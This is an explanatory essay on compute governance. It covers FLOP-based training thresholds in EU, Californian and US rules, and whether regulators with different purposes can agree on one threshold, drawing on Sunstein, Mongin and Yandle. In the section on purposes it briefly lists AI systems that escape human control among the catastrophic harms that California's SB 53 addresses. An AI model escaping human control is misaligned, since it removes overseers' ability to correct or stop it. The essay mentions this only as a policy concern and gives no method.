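# Can regulators agree on a compute-governance rule while disagreeing about its purpose?

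## What are compute rules, and what are they meant to do?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to build and run it. A government can limit who buys the most powerful chips, require the owners of large data centres to declare what they own, or attach legal duties to any AI model built with more than a stated amount of computation. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government about very large models. President Trump revoked that order on taking office, but the European Union and California have similar compute thresholds in force.

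Supporters of compute rules want different things from them. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, some want to stay ahead of a rival state, and some mainly want to know what AI companies are doing. Whether they can agree on a single rule depends partly on what the rule counts and what it requires.

### Counting compute

"Compute" can mean hardware or the amount of work the hardware does. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

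This total is easy to confuse with a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. Rules use both quantities. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

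For language models there is a handy way to estimate the total. A model is, roughly, a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them as the model processes text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the text forward through the model to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four is six, so:

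training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This count comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) offers it to companies as a way to estimate the training compute of some large language models.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 36% of California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have to stop at about 4 trillion tokens to stay under the EU's threshold and would need about 42 trillion to reach California's.

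*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a real model almost exactly at this point. Meta's largest model of that generation has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The paper reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, matching the formula.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. In the worked case, 10,000 A100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 38 weeks. With either method, the Commission asks for an estimate that the company judges accurate to within 30%. An error of that size in either direction would leave this model between the two lines.

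Many models with newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so the formula should count only the parameters in use. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, as in the worked case, but only 13 billion active at a time. By the formula, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds.

Compute is counted differently for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another to compare them with a reference model, and the usual six operations to learn from them. If the model learns from each attempt once, the total is about ten operations per parameter and token, compared with six in ordinary training.

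### Thresholds, reporting duties and licences

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the developer has legal duties. The threshold only sorts models into two groups, so the rule's effect depends on what the law requires for models above it.

Compute rules usually include a duty to report a model, a training run, a computing cluster or an incident to an authority or the public. A developer whose model is above the EU's compute threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's 2025 act, SB 53, applies to what it calls frontier models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the act counts the compute used in the original training run and in later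 changes such as fine-tuning. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers of the largest models must produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A licence is official permission that someone needs before they can legally do something, such as export a chip. It is stronger than a reporting duty because the state can refuse it, whereas a company with only a reporting duty still decides for itself whether to train or sell. Some proposals would combine the two. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a US proposal described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, would require developers of lower-compute models to register and run standard tests, and developers of higher-compute models to get a permit before training or deployment.

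Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds work best as an initial filter. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but officials can know it early and cheaply. Heim and Koessler would therefore have regulators use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then base the required safeguards on what that examination finds.

### Why regulators reach for compute

AI developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for choosing chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute has four properties and that none of the other inputs has all four.

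Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one system, and those chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can usually find a site like that, but they can't show what it is computing, and an owner could hide the machines underground or inside another industrial plant.

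Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A developer must own chips or rent them, and the owner can cut a renter off. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Talent is harder to measure, because metrics such as citation counts favour older researchers and some fields over others.

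Finally, a few companies dominate the supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produced. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A regulator with authority over these firms can influence most of the world's supply. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its summary of the same work, notes that some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. The centre adds that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a rule can target them without covering phones and game consoles.

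These properties could weaken. Sastry and colleagues concede that training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect, and that market shares can change. Their argument compares compute with other inputs, and as a comparison it is persuasive. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, and no other input gets more than one "high".

### The instrument and the purpose

The four properties don't depend on why someone wants to govern AI. A trade ministry can count chips just as a safety regulator can. It therefore helps to distinguish the instrument, meaning the legal device itself (a threshold, a reporting duty or a licence), from the purpose, meaning the result a supporter wants it to produce.

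One set of records from a cloud company could serve three different purposes. Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, required US cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify foreign customers who used enough of it to train a very large model. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers had already proposed the same check to close a gap in the export controls on China, since a company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. They also point out that reports of large compute use could help officials measure the environmental impact of AI.

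Sastry and eighteen coauthors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, set out twelve possible mechanisms for governing compute, but say that they "vary significantly" in which of these, if any, they would want.

### Six purposes

The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state one purpose, which is to address potential catastrophic risk from advanced models. The feared harms include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. A regulator with this purpose wants to know about a model early because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, a finished model can run on relatively few chips and thieves can copy it, so waiting until release may be too late. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds some proposals that set the threshold at the level of current leading models and others that set it above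 every model already in use, to cover only future systems. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Denying capability to rival states calls for a different kind of rule. Sastry and colleagues describe the US chip controls as an attempt to slow adversaries' technological progress, especially in military matters. The US government can't easily make a developer in a rival country file reports, but it can control what American companies sell. A supporter of denial therefore cares about how fast the chips are and who buys them, and may have little interest in counting FLOP after training ends.

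A third group cares about how the rules affect companies. Some in this group want to protect domestic firms and others want to keep competition equal, and these aims can conflict. Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute tracks cost, a threshold can spare small developers and put the burden on rich ones. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, made this explicit. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train before the bill covered it. Critics of licensing fear that permits would instead shut out newcomers and let big companies shape the rules. A government that wants to shelter its own industry also has an obvious reason to favor a high threshold. Participants in the debates on the EU's AI Act noticed that the companies with a lot of compute were mainly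 American, which suggests that a high European threshold would mostly bind foreign companies.

Other supporters mostly want information. Sastry and colleagues say that before Executive Order 14110, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did. Brookings reads SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. These supporters can accept a fairly low compute threshold, limited by how many reports officials can read. There is some tension over who gets the information. The public gains nothing from a confidential filing, while Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of company secrets would be a very attractive target for spies.

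Revenue and bargaining power have more to do with trade in chips than with reports about models. A state that controls a scarce input can charge for access or exchange it for something else. Some critics of the US export controls would have preferred to keep China dependent on supply chains that democracies dominate, which would preserve the threat of cutting it off later. A total ban serves this purpose poorly because it earns nothing and leaves no supply that the state can threaten to cut off.

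The last purpose is to slow AI development so that safety research or society can catch up. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on chip production, but warn that it would raise prices, which would most hurt people who already struggle to afford compute, and that it would not let the government choose who gets the chips. They also sketch a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them gradually. If it judged progress too fast, it might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest for six months or more. They call this a sweeping power and leave open whether anyone should have it. A simpler option is a ceiling on the FLOP used to train any one model, perhaps with narrow exceptions.

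The table compares these preferences. Except for the positions credited to a source above, its entries are inferences from what each aim would require.

| What the supporter wants | What to measure | How high to set the line | Who should report | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophic harm | Training compute, then dangerous capabilities | Near or just above the leading models; lower for biology | Developers, before training ends | Tests, safeguards, power to halt a release |
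| Deny capability to rivals | Speed and number of chips; identity of the buyer | Below what a rival needs for a leading model | Chip exporters and cloud companies | Refusal of a licence |
| Protect domestic firms or equal competition | Training compute together with cost | Above the firms that the supporter wants to spare | The largest developers only | Duties for large firms, no permit for newcomers |
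| Inform regulators and the public | Training compute, clusters, incidents | Fairly low, within what officials can read | Developers and data-centre owners | Publication or a confidential file |
| Gain revenue or bargaining power | Number and value of chips sold | Wherever buyers will still pay | Chip exporters | A licence in return for money or concessions |
| Slow development | Total chip supply; training compute | Low enough to bind the leading developers | Chipmakers and developers | A quota, or a ban above the ceiling |

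The widest gap is in the last column. Once the company files its report, someone who wants information has it, but someone who wants to slow development gains very little until a limit follows.

Supporters often have more than one of these aims, and the laws they write reflect that. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature cites catastrophic risk and also its intent "to create more transparency". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. A supporter who wants transparency from the biggest developers may be satisfied with the threshold of 10^26 operations, while one concerned about catastrophe has reason, by the legislature's own account, to seek further legislation.

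## How can people agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it?

A legislator who wants transparency and another who fears a catastrophe can both vote for SB 53 without settling what the law is for. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". People accept the same rule or result, and perhaps a modest explanation for it, but don't agree on the deeper theory that would justify it.

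Sunstein was thinking mostly about judges. A panel of judges has to decide many cases quickly, and its members may have irreconcilable views about liberty or punishment. They can still reach a decision if they agree on who should win and on a narrow reason why. A year later, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) wrote that people reach such agreements by turning from the abstraction they disagree on to something more particular.

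Legislators can do the same. Sunstein's example is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we have obligations to nature itself, others value species because they keep ecosystems stable, and others hope an obscure plant will one day provide a medicine. All of them can support a law that protects the plant.

### Three kinds of incomplete agreement

Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of agreement by what people still disagree about. In one kind, people may agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators often reach this kind of agreement when they create an agency and tell it to make its rules "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving officials to work out what the word means.

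People may also agree on a moderately general principle while disagreeing about both the reasons for it and how to apply it. Sunstein mentions the principle that a government may not restrict speech unless it can show a clear and present danger. One supporter may defend this because free speech has good consequences, and another because people have a right to speak whatever the consequences. They may also disagree about whether the government may stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan, because the principle alone doesn't settle that.

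Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular result and on the low-level rule that explains it. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a particular defendant, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment.

A compute threshold, like a speed limit, is a number that applies to everyone who exceeds it. Everyone knows how to measure a driver's speed and roughly what happens to someone caught speeding, but a figure of 10^26 FLOP doesn't specify which compute counts or what a developer above it must do. Two legislators could agree on the figure while one means the original training run and the other means to include later fine-tuning. One might expect a developer above the threshold to file a report, and the other might expect it to need a permit.

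A bare number is therefore more like the free-speech principle than the speed limit, because it leaves open both its purpose and the details of its application. Once a statute specifies what to count and what the developer must do, its supporters have agreed on a particular result. SB 53 mostly does this, since it counts later changes to a model and lists the developer's duties. At the other extreme, a declaration that governments should oversee the most powerful AI systems is agreement on an abstract principle, and probably few people would object to signing it.

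Filling in the details can also lose supporters. Someone who wants only information may back a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, then withdraw on learning that it triggers a permit. This makes a majority harder to assemble, but the people who backed the threshold before the details were filled in had never agreed on a permit.

### Why leave the theory out?

Sunstein gives several reasons to welcome incomplete agreements. The most obvious is that people who can't agree on first principles still have to make decisions in limited time. He also thinks such agreements make losing less damaging. If a court decides a case on narrow grounds, it rules against the losing side without declaring that side's whole outlook mistaken, and the same outlook may prevail elsewhere. Incomplete agreements also leave room for people to change their minds as they learn more, which matters for a technology that changes as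 fast as AI.

These reasons are strongest for judges. Sunstein says that legislatures also make incompletely theorized agreements, but that there is no taboo on invoking grand theories in democratic debate. A senator may campaign on a theory of justice, while federal judges aren't elected to impose one. Legislatures and executive agencies make most compute rules, so not all of Sunstein's case for judicial modesty applies to the people making them. The practical part does, as it did for the US Sentencing Commission, which gave up on finding a theory of punishment and based its guidelines mainly on past sentences.

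Sunstein also warns that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome. Everyone might understand a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, but the rule would still be unjust and inefficient.

### Lindblom's test and Rawls's consensus

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could try to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then search for the policy that serves them best. Lindblom thought this would take an enormous amount of inquiry, and that real administrators compare a few policies and a few values at a time.

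An administrator who works this way has no agreed list of goals to check the result against. *Muddling Through*, a set of university course notes, summarises Lindblom's alternative, which is that a policy typically counts as good if analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a shared objective. His example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals supported it because they wanted a stronger federal welfare programme, and conservatives supported it because they hoped it would weaken union demands for private pensions.

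Sunstein holds that agreement makes a decision possible, and Lindblom also treats it as evidence that the decision is a good one. Lindblom's claim is much stronger, and the objection from spurious unanimity, discussed below, is aimed at it.

The American political philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, which he called an overlapping consensus. He hoped that people with different religions and philosophies in a free society could all endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Sunstein acknowledges the resemblance, since both ideas are meant to produce stability among people who disagree deeply. But he says Rawls is more interested in people who disagree on particulars and agree on abstractions, while his own subject is people who disagree on general principles and agree on individual cases.

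Compute rules fit Sunstein's description better. Supporters of a chip-export control and supporters of a reporting duty aren't working from a shared theory of justice, and they don't need one to agree on a threshold. Rawls, however, distinguished an overlapping consensus, which people support on moral grounds, from a modus vivendi, a truce that both sides keep only while it serves their interests. If the balance of power shifts, the stronger side has no reason to keep the truce. A state that accepts a compute limit only because it is behind is in a modus vivendi, and so is a company that accepts a threshold only because its rivals are above it.

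### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They worried about a split between researchers who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas thought policymakers would listen more to the two groups if they made joint proposals, and that the groups could do so without resolving their differences.

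They set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying dispute should look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there isn't time to try, and both sides should share a practical problem that urgently needs to be dealt with. They suggest policies against AI-generated disinformation as one candidate. People worried about present harms want to protect public debate now, while people worried about the long term want a society that can still reason well when more dangerous systems arrive.

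Stix and Maas support their case for unity with three episodes from the history of technology. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced debate about nanotechnology to a caricature, and they think the field lost a chance to influence policy. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set common standards for experiments with recombinant DNA. In the third episode, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and built relationships with both American officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

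These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they agree on what to ask for, but Stix and Maas don't show that the experts at Asilomar, or those who opposed missile defences, had different reasons for asking. We also can't tell from three brief examples how often a united group fails. The endangered-species law is better evidence that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on its purpose.

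Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal has limits. An agreement that bypasses the underlying dispute may be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and a new question could suddenly divide its supporters. They regard it as a stopgap. Acting early may also cut off discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. People may think they have agreed on a policy when they have agreed only that developers should behave responsibly, which would commit nobody to anything while discouraging further argument. Stix and Maas also admit that others could contest their judgement that AI policy is urgent and the disputes intractable.

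### When opposite predictions produce agreement

Suppose a government is considering a licence for AI chip exports, and two officials, A and B, support it. A wants fewer chips to leave the country. She gains 1 if the licence restricts exports and loses 1 if it expands them, which could happen if officials used it to approve sales the government had previously blocked. B wants more exports, so he gains 1 if the licence expands them and loses 1 if it restricts them. Without the licence, both get 0.

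Each of them is 90% sure of getting the outcome they want. A's expected gain is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

B's is also 0.8, so the two officials are unanimous. But the licence can't both restrict exports and expand them. Let p be the probability that it restricts them. A's expected gain is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and B's is 1 − 2p, which add up to zero whatever p is. If p is 0.9, A can expect to gain 0.8 and B to lose 0.8. If p is 0.5, neither can expect to gain anything.

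The apparent joint gain of 1.6 comes entirely from their contradictory predictions. If paperwork for the licence reduced each one's payoff by 0.1, both would still support it because each would expect to gain 0.7, but under any shared probability they would together expect to lose 0.2.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He was attacking the Pareto principle, an idea central to welfare economics, under which society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin thinks a bare preference gives an observer no reason to act, so the observer must look at the reasons behind it. If those reasons conflict, the observer needs a further principle to choose between them, which the Pareto principle doesn't provide.

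Mongin's example is a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people. The other group wants to preserve that way of life and expects only a little extra traffic. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin says an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

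Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the point with a duel. Each gentleman values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. He should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and two people can't both have such a good chance of beating each other. But if both are confident enough, both prefer the duel. Gilboa and his coauthors would have society follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that, under this condition, society's beliefs and values are weighted combinations of individual beliefs and individual values, respectively. With equal weights, society would put the chance that the licence restricts exports at 50% and would be indifferent to the licence, because A's gain and B's loss would cancel.

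This may be too strict, since people rarely agree on exact probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a weaker test. A deal passes if there is some single belief under which everyone would favour it. In their example, an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. The investor can bear the risk and would put in money even at 30%, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. The deal between A and B fails the test because no value of p gives both of them a gain.

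It would pass if the licence also gave both officials something they wanted. Suppose the licence produces records of who buys the chips, and these records are worth 0.3 to each official whatever happens to exports. Both can then expect a gain under any shared probability between 0.35 and 0.65. One of them may still be badly disappointed, but the agreement no longer depends on the two holding contradictory beliefs.

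Much of the good reply to this objection comes from the people who raised it. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that unanimity can't justify the duel, not that it should be called off. Mongin likewise says that an observer may end up supporting the bridge for other reasons. He also distinguishes preferring something from deciding it. A legislature's vote has authority because citizens are entitled to govern themselves, and he doubts that spurious unanimity is serious enough to call that authority into question. If A and B vote for the licence, it is a valid law, but they can't cite their agreement as proof that it is a good one, which is a problem for Lindblom's test.

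### What silence about reasons can hide

Mongin thinks disagreements about values are a problem too, even when everyone agrees about the effects. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" want the first result and dislike the second, the "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, and both groups think the bridge is worth it on balance. Mongin says that an observer still has no reason to endorse their common preference. Gilboa and colleagues disagree in their work on betting. They accept unanimity when there is no uncertainty because "tastes cannot be wrong".

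The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask who is judging. Mongin is right that an outsider deciding whether the bridge is good for the country can't just count the groups in favour. But the cynics and the sentimentalists each predicted accurately and got a result they prefer, so neither group has been fooled or has an obvious reason to back out later.

Agreement about effects can also mislead people if each knows something the others don't. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume the other person drew a black one and say "odd". If both drew white balls, both will say "odd" even though the total is two. Once they heard each other's answers, they would realize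 that both had drawn white balls and correct themselves.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the duel paper's restricted condition, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems to cases in which differences in tastes and beliefs cancel out.

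This result is awkward for incompletely theorized agreements because it suggests that keeping quiet about reasons can have a drawback. Two agencies might each support a chip licence because of evidence in their own files, when a short conversation might persuade both to oppose it. They can avoid this problem by sharing their evidence about what the licence would do, without arguing about what matters most. Sunstein defends silence about people's deepest commitments, so he could accept this without giving up much.

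### One word with several meanings

Agreement can also be hollow when people use the same word to mean different things. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalled asking around thirty people what they meant by "consciousness". Some described introspection, some pleasure and pain, and others something closer to alertness. People with such different ideas can all say that consciousness is morally valuable and sound as if they agree. Critch called this a conflationary alliance. Its members have a reason to keep the word vague, since a clear definition would exclude some of them.

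The word "safety" could easily allow the same kind of agreement in AI policy. One reader might take the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in Executive Order 14110 to mean AI that won't help anyone build a biological weapon, another to mean AI that treats job applicants fairly, and a third to mean models that foreign spies can't steal. All three could support the order without noticing that they want different things from it.

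People in a conflationary alliance mistake a shared word for a shared aim. In the agreements Sunstein describes, people can know that their aims differ, because they agree on the rule itself. We can tell the two apart by replacing the disputed word with each supporter's own definition and checking whether they still want the same rule. Two people who mean different things by "safety" may both want developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, in which case their agreement doesn't depend on the word. If one of them wants this reporting rule and the other wants a ban on discriminatory hiring software, they never agreed on a rule.

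A compute threshold suits this kind of agreement reasonably well because people are less likely to interpret a number differently than a word. But laws also need words, if only to define what counts as training, and people can interpret those differently.

The same confusion can make people appear to disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI risk by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about AI and human relationships with pessimistic ones, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in only about a quarter of the pairs. Many of the guests were making claims about different things, and part of the dispute was over what counts as a genuine human connection.

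### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle, a former government regulator, gave alliances between moral and commercial interests their best-known name, "bootleggers and Baptists." He pointed out that both groups in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, especially on the Sabbath, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors closed for the day. Yandle added that regulators were happy too, because the laws were easy to administer.

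In AI, a safety campaigner might want an expensive licensing process for large models because it would catch dangerous ones. A rich developer might want the same process because its smaller rivals couldn't afford it. The campaigner would provide a respectable argument, the developer would provide money and lobbyists, and a threshold in FLOP would give officials something simple to administer.

This alliance is suspicious, but it needn't involve spurious unanimity. Suppose a town's bars would normally sell 100 drinks on a Sunday, and bootleggers sell 30 when the bars close. Drinking falls by 70, which pleases the Baptists, and the bootleggers gain 30 sales. Both groups could predict this outcome and support the law. If the bootleggers sold all 100 drinks, however, the Baptists would have changed only who got paid. We can't infer which of these will happen from the bootleggers' motives, so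 someone has to find out how much people drink.

One reply to Yandle is that a rule can be good even if some of its supporters are greedy. But commercial supporters also influence the rule's details. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to stop their customers from switching to cleaner western coal. The resulting rules in effect made new coal plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned the cleaner coal. This gave environmentalists stricter regulation but also protected demand for some of the dirtiest coal.

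A bare compute threshold is open to the same treatment because it leaves many details unsettled. A developer that is content with a headline figure of 10^26 FLOP may care a great deal about the licence fee or whether a rival's fine-tuning counts. People who support a rule on moral grounds can safely ignore their allies' motives only after reading its details.

### Differences over values and differences over effects

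These objections are strongest when supporters disagree about what a rule will do, and weaker when they expect the same effects but value them differently. The distinction also matters after a rule comes into force, because its effects start to show.

Consider A and B again, without the paperwork or the records. Suppose the first year's export figures are ten times as likely if the licence restricts exports as if it expands them. B initially put the chance of restriction at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The figures multiply those odds by ten, giving 10 to 9, or about 53%. His expected gain falls from 0.8 to about −0.05, so he now has a reason to oppose the licence. The figures please A, whose confidence that the licence restricts exports rises from 90% to about 99%, but she has lost B as an ally.

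Two people, C and D, might support a public reporting duty for different reasons. C wants reports because they might reveal a dangerous model, and D wants them because she thinks citizens are entitled to know what powerful companies are building. Both expect the reports to be informative, so they will keep supporting the duty if that happens and be disappointed if companies file empty ones. Evidence about the reports will therefore change their support in the same direction, though perhaps not by the same amount, without giving either of them a reason to adopt the other's values.

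Their agreement isn't permanent either. If someone proposes making the reports confidential, C may accept and D will probably object, even if neither has learned anything new about AI. But C and D will agree until someone makes a new proposal, whereas A and B will disagree once the results come in.

Real supporters of compute rules presumably disagree in both ways, and the podcast study provides the closest evidence of the proportions. Koçak and colleagues broke each guest's argument into premises and looked for the "root" disagreements between optimists and pessimists, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. On existential risk from AI, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts, and only 11.1% were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree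 about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Koçak and colleagues think evidence can update forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes, while disputes about values need negotiation or a change of framing. This complicates Stix and Maas's first condition, because a dispute about how fast AI will improve may be intractable for a legislature that has to vote this year but won't remain so indefinitely.

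The study is a limited guide to compute rules because its subjects were podcast guests discussing whether AI is dangerous. Supporters of compute rules also disagree about trade, revenue and national advantage, so differences over values are probably more common among them. The study's comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs shows how disagreements about facts and values can mix. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the labour market will correct itself, which time may settle, and about what society owes the people who lose out even if most others gain, which time won't settle.

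## When do different purposes accept the same threshold, and for how long?

Someone who supports a compute threshold usually has an acceptable range, meaning the figures they would prefer to having no rule. People with different purposes can agree on a threshold if their ranges overlap. But AI developers keep using more compute and getting more out of each FLOP, so a figure that suits everyone this year may not suit them next year.

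### Two regulators and one number

Imagine two regulators. To prevent a catastrophe, the safety regulator wants the rule to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. She thinks training such a model takes at least U FLOP, so she accepts any threshold at or below U. The small-business regulator wants to spare firms that can't afford the paperwork. He accepts any threshold at or above L, which he sets at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

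The two regulators can agree on any threshold from L to U if L is no greater than U. Suppose the largest run used 10^26 FLOP, which makes L 10^25, and U is also 10^26. The shared range then runs from the EU's threshold to California's. If U were 5 × 10^24 instead, no threshold would satisfy both regulators.

The safety regulator in the model is stricter than many real ones. She would rather have no rule than one that misses some dangerous AI models. That preference makes sense mainly if a weak rule would take the place of a stronger one.

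It also assumes that she knows U. Suppose she thinks U is between 10^25 and 10^27, with every part of that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. If she will tolerate a 10% chance that the threshold is too high, she can accept a threshold only a tenth of the way up the scale, at 10^25.2, or about 1.6 × 10^25. The shared range then runs from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25, even though her middle estimate of U is 10^26. Research that reduced her uncertainty about U could widen the shared range without changing what either regulator wants.

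### The same rule makes different mistakes

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described rules as generalizations in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant owner whose customers have been bothered by a dog might put up a sign that says "No dogs allowed." The purpose is to keep out whatever disturbs the diners, but the rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy children. The staff apply it anyway, because if they admitted any dog that seemed calm, they would have to judge each animal at the door, which the sign was supposed to spare them.

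A compute threshold is also a generalization, but its supporters have several purposes, and which cases it gets wrong depends on the purpose. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A rich company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and tests find nothing dangerous in it. The safety regulator considers the rule over-inclusive here, while the small-business regulator has no complaint because the company can afford the paperwork. Then a start-up spends all its money on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and produces a model that can plan cyberattacks. The safety regulator is glad the rule covers this model, but the small-business regulator thinks the rule should exempt such a firm.

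If another start-up builds an equally dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP, the two regulators' judgments reverse. She now thinks the rule covers too few models, while he thinks it is working. Lowering the threshold would address her complaint but make his worse. So evidence of a threshold's errors isn't enough for its supporters to decide which way to move it.

### How long the range lasts

As developers find better algorithms and data, they need less compute to reach the same ability, so U falls. The largest training run keeps growing, so L rises. If U falls threefold a year and L rises fivefold, then after t years:

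L = 10^25 × 5^t

U = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

The two are equal when 15^t = 10, so the range closes after t = ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months. If U falls sixfold a year, the range closes after ln 10 / ln 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months.

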